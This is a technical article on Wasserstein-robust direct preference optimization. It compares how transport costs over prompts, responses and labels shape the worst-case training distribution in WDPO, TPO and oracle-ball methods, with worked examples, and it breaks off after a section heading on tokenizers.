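# Wasserstein-Robust Direct Preference Optimization and the Choice of Distance Between Responses

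## Direct preference optimization, worst-case training and transport distance

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between pairs of responses. An annotator, human or automatic, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then makes the marked answer more likely relative to the other. The comparisons come from particular annotators at a particular time, but the model later serves other people. Wasserstein-robust DPO is meant to prepare the model for that difference by training it against the worst dataset within a fixed distance of the collected one. The distance adds up the sizes of the changes needed to turn the collected comparisons into other comparisons. It therefore depends on the size assigned to each kind of change, such as changing a word in a response, rewording a prompt or reversing the annotator's verdict.

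### Preference records and the DPO loss

A preference record contains a prompt $x$, two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a label showing which one the annotator preferred. Suppose the prompt is "Can I take this pill with wine?", the responses are "Ask your doctor first" and "The pill is safe", and the annotator prefers the first.

DPO needs a model of how such verdicts arise, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns every response a hidden score $r(x,y)$, called a reward, and makes the probability of a verdict depend on the difference between two rewards:

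$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a separate network to estimate $r$. They then train the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate network. The best model under that penalized objective has a known form: its probability for a response is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving this for the reward gives

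$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ sums over all possible responses, and nobody can compute it. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. What remains is the margin, written here with the preferred response first:

$$m = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right).$$

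The loss on the record is $-\log\sigma(m) = \log(1+\exp(-m))$. A positive margin $m$ means that the trained model has shifted toward the labeled preference, relative to the reference.

Suppose that, for the pill record, the trained model gives "Ask your doctor first" a log-probability of −9 and the reference gives it −12, a log-ratio of +3. For "The pill is safe", the trained model gives −10 and the reference gives −8, a log-ratio of −2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (3+2) = 0.5$ and the loss is about 0.474. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693.

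Reversing the label changes the sign of the margin and raises the loss on the pill record by exactly 0.5, to about 0.974. For any record, the increase equals the original margin $m$, because $\log(1+e^{m}) - \log(1+e^{-m}) = m$. Reversing a label therefore raises the loss most on the records where the model agrees most strongly with the original label.

### Training against the worst distribution

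Ordinary DPO minimizes the average loss over the collected records, which is sensible if future comparisons resemble past ones. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) is motivated by the concern that they may not, since preferences vary with region, demographic group and period.

Distributionally robust optimization is the general tool for this situation. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. The decision-maker names a set of distributions that might turn out to be the true one, the ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$, and picks the decision with the best result under the least favourable member. For DPO the decision is the vector of model parameters $\theta$, and the problem reads

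$$\min_\theta \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,[\ell(z;\theta)],$$

where $z$ is a preference record and $\ell$ its DPO loss. If the comparisons that the model meets in use follow some distribution in $\mathcal{P}$, their expected loss cannot exceed the inner maximum. For distributions outside $\mathcal{P}$ the formula promises nothing.

Early work defined $\mathcal{P}$ using moments such as means and variances. As Kuhn and colleagues point out, very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets include many distributions that ample data would rule out. The later approach, which robust DPO follows, includes every distribution within a radius $\rho$ of a nominal distribution, in practice the training data. This requires a way to measure the distance between two distributions.

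### The Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance treats a distribution as a quantity of mass spread over points, and asks for the cheapest way to rearrange one distribution into another. It needs a transport cost $d(z,z')$, also called the ground metric, which prices the change of one point into another. A transport plan $T(z,z')$ lists how much mass goes from each $z$ to each $z'$. The amounts leaving each point must add up to the first distribution $P$, and the amounts arriving must add up to the second, $Q$. The distance of order $p$ is

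$$W_p(P,Q) = \left(\min_T \sum_{z,z'} T(z,z')\, d(z,z')^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

Xu and colleagues omit the outer power $1/p$ from their definition of the Wasserstein distance. This root keeps the distance in the same units as the cost. The dual formula they quote later uses the radius as $\rho^p$, which fits the definition with the root.

Three short answers to the pill question show the arithmetic:

- A: "The pill is safe"
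- B: "The pill is not safe"
- C: "Ask your doctor first"

Let the cost be the number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one response into another. Then A and B are 1 apart, A and C are 4 apart, and B and C are 5 apart. Suppose the collected data are half A and half C, with no B.

Turning the A half of "half A, half C" into B gives "half B, half C", which lies at $W_1 = 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. Two plans reach "half A, half B". The direct plan turns C into B, for a total of $0.5 \times 5 = 2.5$ at order 1. The indirect plan turns C into A and the old A into B, for the same total of $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 1 = 2.5$. Order 2 squares the distances, so one long move counts for more than several shorter moves of the same total length. The direct plan then totals $0.5 \times 25 = 12.5$ before the root and the indirect plan totals $0.5 \times 16 + 0.5 \times 1 = 8.5$, so the indirect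 plan is optimal and $W_2 = \sqrt{8.5} \approx 2.92$.

| Target distribution | $W_1$, word edits | $W_2$, word edits | $W_1$, 0/1 cost | KL divergence from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| half B, half C | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 | infinite |
| half A, half B | 2.5 | 2.92 | 0.5 | infinite |
| 90% A, 10% C | 1.6 | 2.53 | 0.4 | 0.37 |

A Wasserstein ball is the set of all distributions within radius $\rho$ of the data. At order 1 with $\rho = 0.5$, the ball here contains the mixture in which every "safe" has become "not safe". It excludes the third mixture, which only shows more of A and less of C, because each unit of mass moved from C to A adds 4 to the distance. Counting words makes negation the smallest possible edit, though few readers would consider it so. In *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of transport methods, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) describe the transport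 cost as the place where a designer encodes what counts as close, and list a badly specified cost among the choices that decide whether a method works.

### Reweighting records and moving them

The last column of the table covers divergences, another family of distances. A divergence compares the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to each point and does not depend on how close the points are to each other. The best known is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_z Q(z)\log\big(Q(z)/P(z)\big)$, which is infinite if $Q$ gives any mass to a point where $P$ has none. Every distribution in a KL ball around a finite dataset therefore only reweights the collected records.

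KLDPO, the companion method of Xu and colleagues, approximates the worst case by multiplying the weight of record $i$ by a factor proportional to $\exp(\ell_i/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a temperature. At $\tau = 1$, a record whose loss is 0.5 higher than another's gets about 1.65 times the weight. Reweighting helps when the data already include the future population but underrepresent it. If no annotator saw the answer "The pill is not safe", reweighting cannot add it to the data.

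A Wasserstein ball, by contrast, can include distributions containing records that nobody collected. If a new record lies at distance $d$ from the nearest collected record, and $d$ exceeds the radius $\rho$, a ball of order $p$ allows the new record at most a share $(\rho/d)^p$ of the total mass. With $\rho = 0.5$ and a text 500 edits away, the limit is one part in a thousand at order 1 and one part in a million at order 2. Even gibberish can receive a small share unless its distance from every collected record is infinite. *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (2023) describes both divergence balls and Wasserstein balls with one formula. It gives every record a weight and writes a divergence ball as a transport problem in which changing the weight has a finite transport cost and changing the record has an infinite one.

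Between the two families stands the 0/1 cost, which charges 1 for any change whatever and 0 for none. The cheapest plan leaves in place all the mass that $P$ and $Q$ share and pays 1 per unit for the rest, so

$$W_1(P,Q) = 1 - \sum_z \min\{P(z),Q(z)\} = \tfrac12\sum_z |P(z)-Q(z)|.$$

This is the total variation distance. Jian and Yang (2026) use the same reduction for group proportions in the data in *TPO*, a robust variant of DPO with separate balls for different kinds of shift. Their reason is that groups have no natural geometry. Responses do have some geometry, which the 0/1 cost discards, so both mixtures in the table that contain B are at a distance of exactly 0.5.

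Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) developed the total-variation version of DPO in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. A total-variation ball of radius 0.1 over all possible records would let a tenth of the data change into anything. Mandal and colleagues avoid this by defining total variation as a divergence, through the ratio of the two distributions, and their algorithm only reweights the records in each training batch. In a batch of ten with radius 0.1, the worst case moves all the weight of the record with the lowest loss to the record with the highest, which then counts double. Their stated aim is robustness to a change in prompts, but the computation includes only prompts that were collected. In their conclusion, they call a distance designed for text an interesting direction and say the real question is how to devise one.

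### The joint formulation and its missing metric

Xu and colleagues proposed the Wasserstein version, WDPO. They treat the whole record as one point $z = (x, y_1, y_2, s)$, where the label $s$ takes one of two values, and build the nominal distribution $P^\circ$ in the order in which the data arise: draw a prompt, sample two responses independently from the starting model, and draw the label from the Bradley-Terry model. The robust problem is then

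$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{P:\, W_p(P,P^\circ)\le\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,[\ell(z;\theta)],$$

with the training set standing in for $P^\circ$ in practice. A single budget covers everything. The worst case may spend it on rewording prompts, rewriting responses, reversing labels, or any mixture of these, wherever a unit of cost buys the largest rise in loss. Jian and Yang accordingly class WDPO as a method for overall shift, with no dedicated component for shift in groups, prompts or preferences.

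How the budget is used depends on the metric $d$ over complete records, which Xu and colleagues never specify. Their proofs require only that the space is bounded, that distances are never negative, and that the distance from a record to itself is zero. Any metric meets the first requirement when responses have a maximum length, because the set of possible texts is then finite. The resulting bound on the estimation error does not contain $d$ or $\rho$ explicitly. They enter only through an assumption that every distribution in the ball covers the feature space well enough. The theorem therefore holds whether or not the metric is sensible, and gives no reason to prefer one. Only the implementation uses a specific geometry, since the gradient penalty that replaces the inner maximum uses Euclidean length at the output of the model's embedding layer.

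The gap matters because the distance assigned to one kind of change relative to another determines which shift the model trains against. Suppose the metric adds up the distances for the prompt and the two responses, plus a penalty $\kappa$ if the labels differ. At order 1 with radius 0.1, the worst case can reverse up to one label in ten if $\kappa = 1$. If $\kappa = 10$, it can reverse at most one in a hundred, and most of the allowed distance may then go to changes in the text. Both settings fit the published definition. A strict metric must also assign a positive distance between the record $(x, y_1, y_2)$ with the first response preferred and the record $(x, y_2, y_1)$ with the second preferred, even though they express the same preference and have the same loss.

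An earlier review, also titled *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), lists the transport cost as something the modeller must choose alongside the nominal distribution and the radius. For preference data, with the training set as the nominal distribution, the choices come in roughly this order:

1. Decide which parts of a record may change, and whether the old label still applies once the text has changed.
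2. Set the cost of each permitted change, with text edits and label flips in common units, and choose the order $p$.
3. Choose a loss that a training run can compute in place of the inner maximum, and check which cost that loss really implies.
4. Set the radius. A value such as 0.5 means nothing until the cost has fixed its units.
5. Pick test data that differ from the training data in the way the first two choices describe.

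## Deciding which parts of a preference record may change

A model's eventual users may ask questions other than those in the preference data, see responses written by a different model, or disagree with the annotators about which of the same two answers is better. These differences correspond to changes in the prompt, the responses and the label of a preference record. The transport cost determines how heavily each change is penalized, and a large enough penalty excludes that change from the worst case.

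### A cost with one term for each part

In symbols, the additive cost from the previous section is

$$d(z,z') = d_X(x,x') + \big[d_Y(y_1,y_1') + d_Y(y_2,y_2')\big] + \kappa\,\mathbf{1}[s\neq s'].$$

Here $d_X$ prices a change of prompt, $d_Y$ prices a change to one response, and $\kappa$ is the label-flip cost.

The form comes from ordinary classification. In *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) defined the distance between two labeled examples as the distance between their feature vectors, plus $\kappa$ if the labels differ. Much of their analysis carries over to DPO because logistic regression has the same loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, except that $m$ is the label times a weighted sum of features. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses nearly the same distance and sets $\kappa=\infty$ for a modeler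 who is not interested in mislabeling.

At order 1, a change assigned a positive, finite distance $c$ can affect at most a share $\rho/c$ of the data. An infinite distance rules the change out, since changing even a millionth of the data would make the average distance infinite. If changing a label has distance zero, every label can change without adding to the average.

*Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) illustrates both extremes with a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 8s. It computes the worst-case versions of ten training images at several radii. With $\kappa=\infty$, every altered image keeps its original label, however distorted it becomes. With $\kappa=0$, flipping a label adds nothing to the distance.

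Freezing part of a record also fixes how often each value of that part occurs, because the Wasserstein distance counts reweighting as well as rewriting. If $d_X$ is infinite between different prompts and 20% of the training prompts concern medicine, then exactly 20% do in every distribution in the ball. A developer who expects more medical questions needs a finite distance between prompts or a separate way to reweight topics.

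### WDPO: a joint ball over the whole record

WDPO's single budget covers changes to the prompt, both responses and the label, but the shift that motivates the method changes only the label. In Xu and colleagues' opening example, the training population prefers one completion and the deployment population prefers the other.

By contrast, the trained version of WDPO varies the text and keeps the label fixed. Its gradient penalty measures how much the loss changes when the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the text inside the model, move slightly. The label has no embedding, so WDPO as trained behaves as if $\kappa$ were infinite, even though the definition of the ball allows label flips. Any protection against label flips must come from its protection against changes to the text.

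### TPO: fixed responses, movable prompts and labels

Jian and Yang split the distribution within each group of data into three factors: the prompt, the response pair given the prompt, and the label given both. TPO allows the prompt and label distributions to change, each within its own ball, but keeps the response-pair distribution fixed. They fix it because an offline dataset already determines which pairs the annotators compared. They call the resulting set rectangular, meaning that the worst case for each part has its own limit, so unused room for changing the prompts cannot be used to flip more labels.

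For the prompts, TPO uses the cost

$$c_X = \begin{cases}\tfrac12\lVert h-h'\rVert^2 & \text{if the response pair is the same,}\\ \infty & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are prompt embeddings. This differs from the set that Jian and Yang define first, though they present it as an empirical approximation. In the original set, a prompt that gains probability brings its own response pairs with it, since the distribution of pairs given the prompt stays the same. Under the cost above, the altered prompt keeps the pair recorded with the old prompt. The infinite price also fixes how often each response pair occurs within a group, so the prompt ball cannot give one record more weight at another's expense. Only the group weights can do that.

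### What a label-flip budget does to the loss

The label part of TPO has an exact solution. Jian and Yang order every pair so that the preferred response comes first, which makes every observed label "first preferred". They set the distance between the two labels to 1 and give each record its own ball of radius $\rho$. The Wasserstein distance from the observed label is then the probability $\varepsilon$ of the reversed label, so the ball contains every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and $\rho$.

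Write $\varphi(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})$ for the DPO loss at margin $m$. With probability $\varepsilon$ of a flip, the expected loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(m)+\varepsilon\,\varphi(-m)=\varphi(m)+\varepsilon m,$$

because reversing a label raises the loss by exactly $m$. If $m$ is positive, the worst case takes $\varepsilon=\rho$. If $m$ is negative, a flip would lower the loss, so the worst case leaves the label alone. The robust loss is therefore

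$$\varphi(m)+\rho\max(m,0).$$

For positive $m$ its slope is $-1/(1+e^{m})+\rho$, which is zero at

$$m^\star=\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

The best margin is about 4.6 at $\rho=0.01$ and 2.9 at $\rho=0.05$, and it is zero for $\rho\ge\tfrac12$. Ordinary DPO, with $\rho=0$, has no finite best margin because its loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The table shows the effect at $\rho=0.05$. A negative slope means that training raises the margin.

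| Margin | DPO loss | Robust loss | DPO slope | Robust slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.313 | 1.313 | −0.731 | −0.731 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.499 | −0.378 | −0.328 |
| 2.94 | 0.051 | 0.199 | −0.050 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.302 | −0.002 | +0.048 |

A margin of 0.5, like the pill record's in the previous section, still rises, but slightly more slowly, while a margin of 6 now shrinks.

The formula has two consequences that Jian and Yang do not spell out, the first of which concerns calibration. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin $m$ corresponds to a probability $\sigma(m)$ that an annotator prefers the first response. At the best margin $m^\star$, this probability is $\sigma(m^\star)=1-\rho$, which is exactly right if annotators prefer the other response in a share $\rho$ of such comparisons.

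For positive margins, the robust loss is identical to DPO with smoothed labels. Label smoothing gives the recorded label weight $1-\rho$ and the opposite label weight $\rho$, so the loss is $\varphi(m)+\rho m$ for every margin $m$. The two losses differ only where the model disagrees with the label. At a margin of −1 and $\rho=0.05$, smoothing reduces the slope from −0.731 to −0.681, while the robust loss keeps it at −0.731. For $\rho$ below one half, the same margin minimizes both losses. This part of TPO should therefore offer little to a developer who already smooths labels, beyond a stronger correction on records where the model disagrees with the label.

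The best margin applies to a record taken on its own. In a real model, all records share the same parameters, so training cannot set each margin separately. The label penalty also changes the worst-case prompt. TPO moves the prompt embedding in the direction that raises the robust loss. When a record's margin is above $m^\star$, that loss rises with the margin, so the worst-case prompt makes the model more confident in the recorded verdict.

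### A ball around the annotators' probabilities

TPO's label ball starts from a single verdict and treats it as certain. Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 on a pair, but the dataset records only one verdict. With $\rho=0.05$, the ball contains only probabilities of 0.95 or more for the recorded winner, so it excludes the true probability, which is at most 0.6.

Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, start from the preference probability instead. They study online training, in which the current model writes the responses and a preference oracle (a pool of annotators or a reward model) judges them. The oracle nominally prefers $y_1$ with probability $P^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)$, and the ambiguity set contains every oracle whose probability is within $\rho$ of this on every comparison. If the distance between the two labels is 1, the set allows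 a Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ around each comparison's nominal label distribution. The theory requires every nominal probability to be more than $\rho$ away from 0 and 1, which excludes the certain verdicts that TPO starts from.

Li and colleagues show that, for a fixed model, the worst case adds $\rho$ times the average absolute margin, $\rho\,\mathbb{E}|m|$, to the ordinary loss. The penalty is two-sided because the worst-case oracle can move a probability up or down, whichever raises the loss more. TPO's penalty is one-sided because its starting probability is already at an extreme and can move in only one direction.

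With the response pairs held fixed, the two formulas give different results if the dataset contains the 60-to-40 pair many times. Suppose the model favors the majority's answer and $\rho=0.05$. Of every 100 records, TPO reverses 5% of the 60 that agree with the model and none of the 40 that disagree, which leaves 57% support for the majority's answer. The oracle ball lowers support to 55%. The best margins are 0.28 for TPO and 0.20 for the oracle ball, against 0.41 for ordinary DPO. If the nominal probability is within $\rho$ of one half, the oracle ball makes the best margin zero, so the model learns nothing from that pair.

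An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how strong this effect can be. They trained a small model to choose among 12 candidate responses per prompt, using an oracle biased toward style and redundancy wherever these conflicted with the true reward. At a bias of up to 0.075, robust training lowered the worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932 but raised the loss under the true oracle from 0.6923 to 0.6931. The last figure is $\log 2$, the loss of a model identical to its reference. The average absolute log-ratio difference between responses (the margin before multiplying by $\beta$) also fell from 0.49 to 0.0025. The robust model was less sensitive to the biased oracle because it had learned almost nothing from it and stayed almost exactly at the reference.

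| Design | Prompt | Responses | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| WDPO as defined | may change | may change | may flip, from the same budget |
| WDPO as trained | embeddings move | embeddings move | fixed |
| TPO as trained | embedding moves | fixed | flips with probability up to $\rho$ on each record |
| Oracle ball | from a fixed distribution | from the current model | probability shifts by up to $\rho$ on each comparison |

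### One budget per record or one for the dataset

TPO and the oracle ball limit the label change separately on every record. A joint ball like WDPO's limits only the average over the dataset, and the worst case can concentrate the whole budget on a few records. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues worked out what that does in logistic regression. With their radius written as $\rho$, the worst-case loss is

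$$\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_i\varphi(m_i)+\frac1n\sum_i\max(0,\;m_i-\lambda\kappa).$$

The dual multiplier $\lambda$ replaces the fixed budget with a penalty per unit of transport. Flipping the label on record $i$ raises its loss by $m_i$ and incurs a penalty of $\lambda\kappa$, so the last term affects only records whose margin exceeds $\lambda\kappa$. These are the records on which the model agrees most confidently with the label. The term shrinks as $\kappa$ grows, which the paper describes as trust in the training labels.

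A constructed example of ten preference records with frozen text, $\kappa=1$ and $\rho=0.1$ shows the size of the effect. The margins are 6, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, −1 and −1. The pooled budget allows one complete flip, which goes to the record with margin 6 and raises the average loss by 0.6. With a budget per record, a tenth of each of the eight records with positive margins flips, and the average loss rises by only $0.1\times18/10=0.18$. On the record with margin 6, the slope of the loss with respect to the margin is about +0.10 with a budget per record and about +1.00 with the pooled budget, so pooling pushes about ten times as hard against the model's most confident judgment. It leaves the other nine records with their ordinary DPO loss.

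If training could set every margin independently, the two budgets would give the same best margin. The pooled loss is convex and treats all records alike, so it has a minimum at which all margins are equal. With equal margins it reduces to $\varphi(m)+\rho m$, which is minimized at $m=\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$. In practice the margins differ, because some pairs are easier to separate than others and all the margins depend on the same parameters.

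The choice between a pooled budget and a budget per record should depend on how disagreement is likely to be distributed. Suppose 3% of the prompts concern one contested topic, and the users at deployment reverse every verdict on it. A pooled ball with $\kappa=1$ and radius 0.03 contains this shift. A budget per record contains it only at $\rho=1$, which would allow every other verdict to reverse too. A limit on each record better describes scattered annotator errors. The weakness of pooling is that the most confident records may include arithmetic or plain facts, on which no real population would disagree. A flip cost $\kappa_i$ that varies by record would help. Where several annotators judged the same pair, it could be high for unanimous verdicts and low for split ones, and the flip condition would become $m_i>\lambda\kappa_i$.

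### Swapping the responses reverses the label

A designer who wants to allow changes to the responses but forbid label flips might set $\kappa=\infty$ and leave $d_Y$ finite. The ball would still contain label reversals. This follows from the definitions above and does not come from the cited papers.

Take a record with chosen response $w$, rejected response $l$ and the label "first preferred". Change the first response from $w$ into $l$, change the second from $l$ into $w$, and keep the label. The new record prefers $l$ to $w$. Its margin is $-m$ and its loss is $\varphi(-m)$, exactly as after a label flip. The price is

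$$d_Y(w,l)+d_Y(l,w)=2\,d_Y(w,l).$$

At order 1, a pooled budget $\rho$ is enough to reverse a share of up to $\rho/\big(2\,d_Y(w,l)\big)$ of the data in this way. If distance is measured in word edits, "Ask your doctor first" and "The pill is safe" are 4 apart, so reversing that preference takes 8 edits. "The pill is not safe" and "The pill is safe" are 1 apart, so a reversal takes only 2.

Nearly identical pairs are therefore the easiest to reverse, even though their labels are often more certain than those of very different pairs. A correct solution and a copy with one wrong digit may differ by a single token, yet the label on them is about as certain as any in the dataset. Two long essays may differ in nearly every word while annotators can hardly choose between them, and reversing that uncertain label requires a change hundreds of times as large.

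Swapping $w$ and $l$ raises the loss by $m$, so its return is $m/\big(2\,d_Y(w,l)\big)$ per unit of budget. A swap between similar texts uses little of the budget, but it is not always the most damaging way to spend it. If the model gives nearly the same log-ratio to similar texts, the margin on a near-identical pair is small and so is the return. The return is high when the model separates two similar texts sharply, as a developer wants it to do for the solution with the wrong digit. Turning $l$ into a copy of $w$ uses half as much of the budget as a swap and brings the margin to zero, but it never gives a better return. Since $\varphi$ is convex, moving the margin from $m$ to 0 raises the loss by less than moving it from 0 to $-m$.

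A similar gap appears in ordinary classification. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues remark that setting the flip cost $\kappa=\infty$ expresses a belief that the features determine the label exactly, so that no distribution in the ball gives both labels to the same features. A two-point example contradicts this. Suppose half the data sit at feature value 1 with label +, and half at value 2 with label −. Moving the first half to value 2 has an average transport cost of 0.5 and changes no labels, but value 2 now carries both labels equally often. An infinite flip cost therefore fixes the overall share of each label but not which label goes with which input.

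In WDPO as trained, moving the text of the responses can therefore, in principle, have the same effect as reversing the preference label. But the gradient penalty describes small movements, and a swap moves each response all the way to the other, so this is plausible mainly for pairs that are already close. TPO excludes swaps by assigning an infinite distance to any change in the ordered response pair, so its labels can be reversed only through the label budget.

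A designer who wants to allow edits but not swaps could assign an infinite transport cost to moving either response half or more of the way to the other. This rules out an exact swap but still allows an edit that makes the chosen response worse than the rejected one in some new way.

### Two notations for one preference

The records $(x,a_1,a_2,\text{first preferred})$ and $(x,a_2,a_1,\text{second preferred})$ represent the same preference, but the additive cost puts them $2\,d_Y(a_1,a_2)+\kappa$ apart. For the pill record with $\kappa=1$, swapping the responses and updating the label to match moves the record a distance of 9, while reversing the preference by changing only the label moves it a distance of 1.

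The distance between two datasets then depends on the order in which each pair of responses is stored. Suppose one copy of a dataset always lists the chosen response first and another lists the two responses in random order. The two copies contain the same preferences, but with $\kappa=\infty$ they are infinitely far apart. A radius chosen for one copy has no clear meaning for the other.

The remedy is to treat both notations as one record, written $(x,w,l)$ for prompt, chosen response and rejected response, and to charge the cheaper of the two ways of matching the responses:

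$$\bar d = d_X(x,x')+\min\big\{\,d_Y(w,w')+d_Y(l,l'),\;\; \kappa+d_Y(w,l')+d_Y(l,w')\,\big\}.$$

The first option edits the winner into the new winner and the loser into the new loser. The second flips the verdict and then edits the old loser into the new winner. If $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are metrics and $\kappa$ is positive, $\bar d$ is also a metric, because exchanging the responses while flipping the label preserves all distances under the original cost. Reversing a preference with unchanged texts now has a single cost, $\min\{\kappa,\,2\,d_Y(w,l)\}$, so raising $\kappa$ above $2\,d_Y(w,l)$ gives that verdict no further protection.

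The other two designs avoid the double notation in different ways. TPO puts the chosen response in first position before it applies any cost. Li and colleagues require every oracle in their set to satisfy $P(y_1\succ y_2)=1-P(y_2\succ y_1)$, so any change in the probability for one order produces an equal and opposite change for the other.

### Old labels on new text

When a transport plan edits a response and keeps the label, it creates a labeled comparison that no annotator judged. Suppose an annotator preferred "Ask your doctor first" to "The pill is safe", and the plan changes the preferred response to "Ask your doctor last". The worst-case record still labels that response as preferred, although the annotator judged only the original text.

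Correcting a spelling mistake or replacing a word with a close synonym rarely changes which answer is better, so the original verdict remains a reasonable guess. Training on records edited this way teaches the model to treat equivalent wordings alike. When an edit changes the meaning but the verdict is kept, the record describes a different population, one that would choose the altered answer. That population may not exist, and fitting the model to it weakens distinctions that real readers care about. The cost function has to separate these two kinds of edit because the loss contains no information about which verdicts still hold.

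Even if the responses are frozen, changing the prompt can make the label wrong. If "Can I take this pill with wine?" becomes "Can I take this pill with water?", the plain answer that the pill is safe may now be better than the referral to a doctor. TPO carries the response pair and the label over to the altered prompt. Its label ball allows for a wrong label with probability up to $\rho$, but $\rho$ is the same for a harmless rewording and for a change from wine to water.

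In the digit experiment in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, a reader can look at an altered 3 and judge whether it still looks like a 3. Developers could check preference data in the same way, by showing annotators a sample of the altered comparisons and counting how often they agree with the original label. This works only if the perturbations correspond to readable text.

The online setting of Li and colleagues avoids inherited labels because the oracle labels every new pair the model generates, and the worst case then adjusts the probability of that label. This requires an oracle throughout training. With a fixed dataset, a developer could use a reward model to relabel the edited records, but the result would then depend on that model's errors on unfamiliar text. Without relabeling, a ball over texts is only as sound as its cost function's estimate of which edits leave the annotator's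 preference unchanged.

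## Measuring the distance between responses by token edits

The simplest distance between two responses is the number of tokens that differ. Tokens are the words, word pieces and punctuation marks that a language model reads and writes. Counting them requires no second model and no judgment about meaning. But this distance places many pairs of responses with opposite advice closer together than two wordings of the same advice.

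### Counting edits

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with Hamming distance, which counts only substitutions and so cannot compare texts of different lengths.

To compute it, let $E(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ tokens of text $a$ and the first $j$ tokens of text $b$. Turning $i$ tokens into an empty text takes $i$ deletions, so $E(i,0)=i$, and likewise $E(0,j)=j$. If the tokens $a_i$ and $b_j$ match, then $E(i,j)=E(i-1,j-1)$. Otherwise

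$$E(i,j)=1+\min\{E(i-1,j),\;E(i,j-1),\;E(i-1,j-1)\},$$

where the three options are a deletion, an insertion and a substitution. Two responses of 500 tokens need a table of about 250,000 entries, which a computer fills almost instantly. The result is a true metric, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) points out, so it can serve as the response cost $d_Y$ without further repair.

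Suppose a user asks how much of a medicine to take, and the leaflet gives 10 mg a day. The annotator prefers "You should take 10 mg a day" to "Read the leaflet for the dose". If each word is one token, three altered versions of the preferred response compare as follows.

| Change | New text | Edits | Better response after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted "not" | You should not take 10 mg a day | 1 | Read the leaflet |
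| Wrong digit | You should take 70 mg a day | 1 | Read the leaflet |
| Paraphrase | The correct daily dose is 10 mg | 7 | The stated dose |

The original has seven words, so the paraphrase requires as many edits as replacing every word. It keeps "10 mg", but in a different position, and lining up the two copies doesn't reduce the number of edits.

Simple rules can turn a correct answer into a wrong one with a single edit. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) took 100 correct responses in each of four domains and changed the final letter of a multiple-choice answer, the final number of an arithmetic answer, one operator or constant in a program, or one component of a database query. A verifier confirmed that each edited answer was valid but incorrect. The learned reward under study gave the correct version the highest score in 91.5% to 100% of comparisons. The multiple-choice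 and arithmetic edits left the reasoning unchanged, so the reward may have reflected the contradiction between the reasoning and the new answer.

A ball that includes such edits but keeps the old labels works against this ability. If the model has learned to avoid "70 mg", it has a high loss on records that mark "70 mg" as preferred. Those records dominate the worst case, so training makes the model less sensitive to the difference between 10 and 70.

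### How many records a small ball can change

At most a share $(\rho/c)^p$ of the records can move a distance of $c$ or more, because each one that does adds at least $c^p$ to an average that the ball limits to $\rho^p$. The smallest change to a text is one edit, so setting $c=1$ bounds the share of records that can change at all. With a radius of 0.05, that share is at most 5% at order 1 and 0.25% at order 2, or 3,000 and 150 records in a dataset of 60,000 comparisons. For the seven-edit paraphrase, the limits are 0.71% and about 0.005%.

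Because edits are whole numbers, a small radius leaves most records unchanged and lets a few change by at least one token. With a continuous cost, such as the distance between embeddings, every record could move slightly within the same radius. This difference grows with the order $p$. When the radius is below 1, the share of records that can change, $\rho^p$, shrinks toward zero as $p$ grows, and the ball eventually contains almost nothing except the collected data.

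Allowing one edit in every record requires a radius of 1. At order 1, a ball of that radius also allows 100 edits in one record out of a hundred, which is enough to replace a short answer completely. A designer who wants at most one edit per record has to set that limit separately, by assigning an infinite transport cost to any larger change.

### Tokenizers and length

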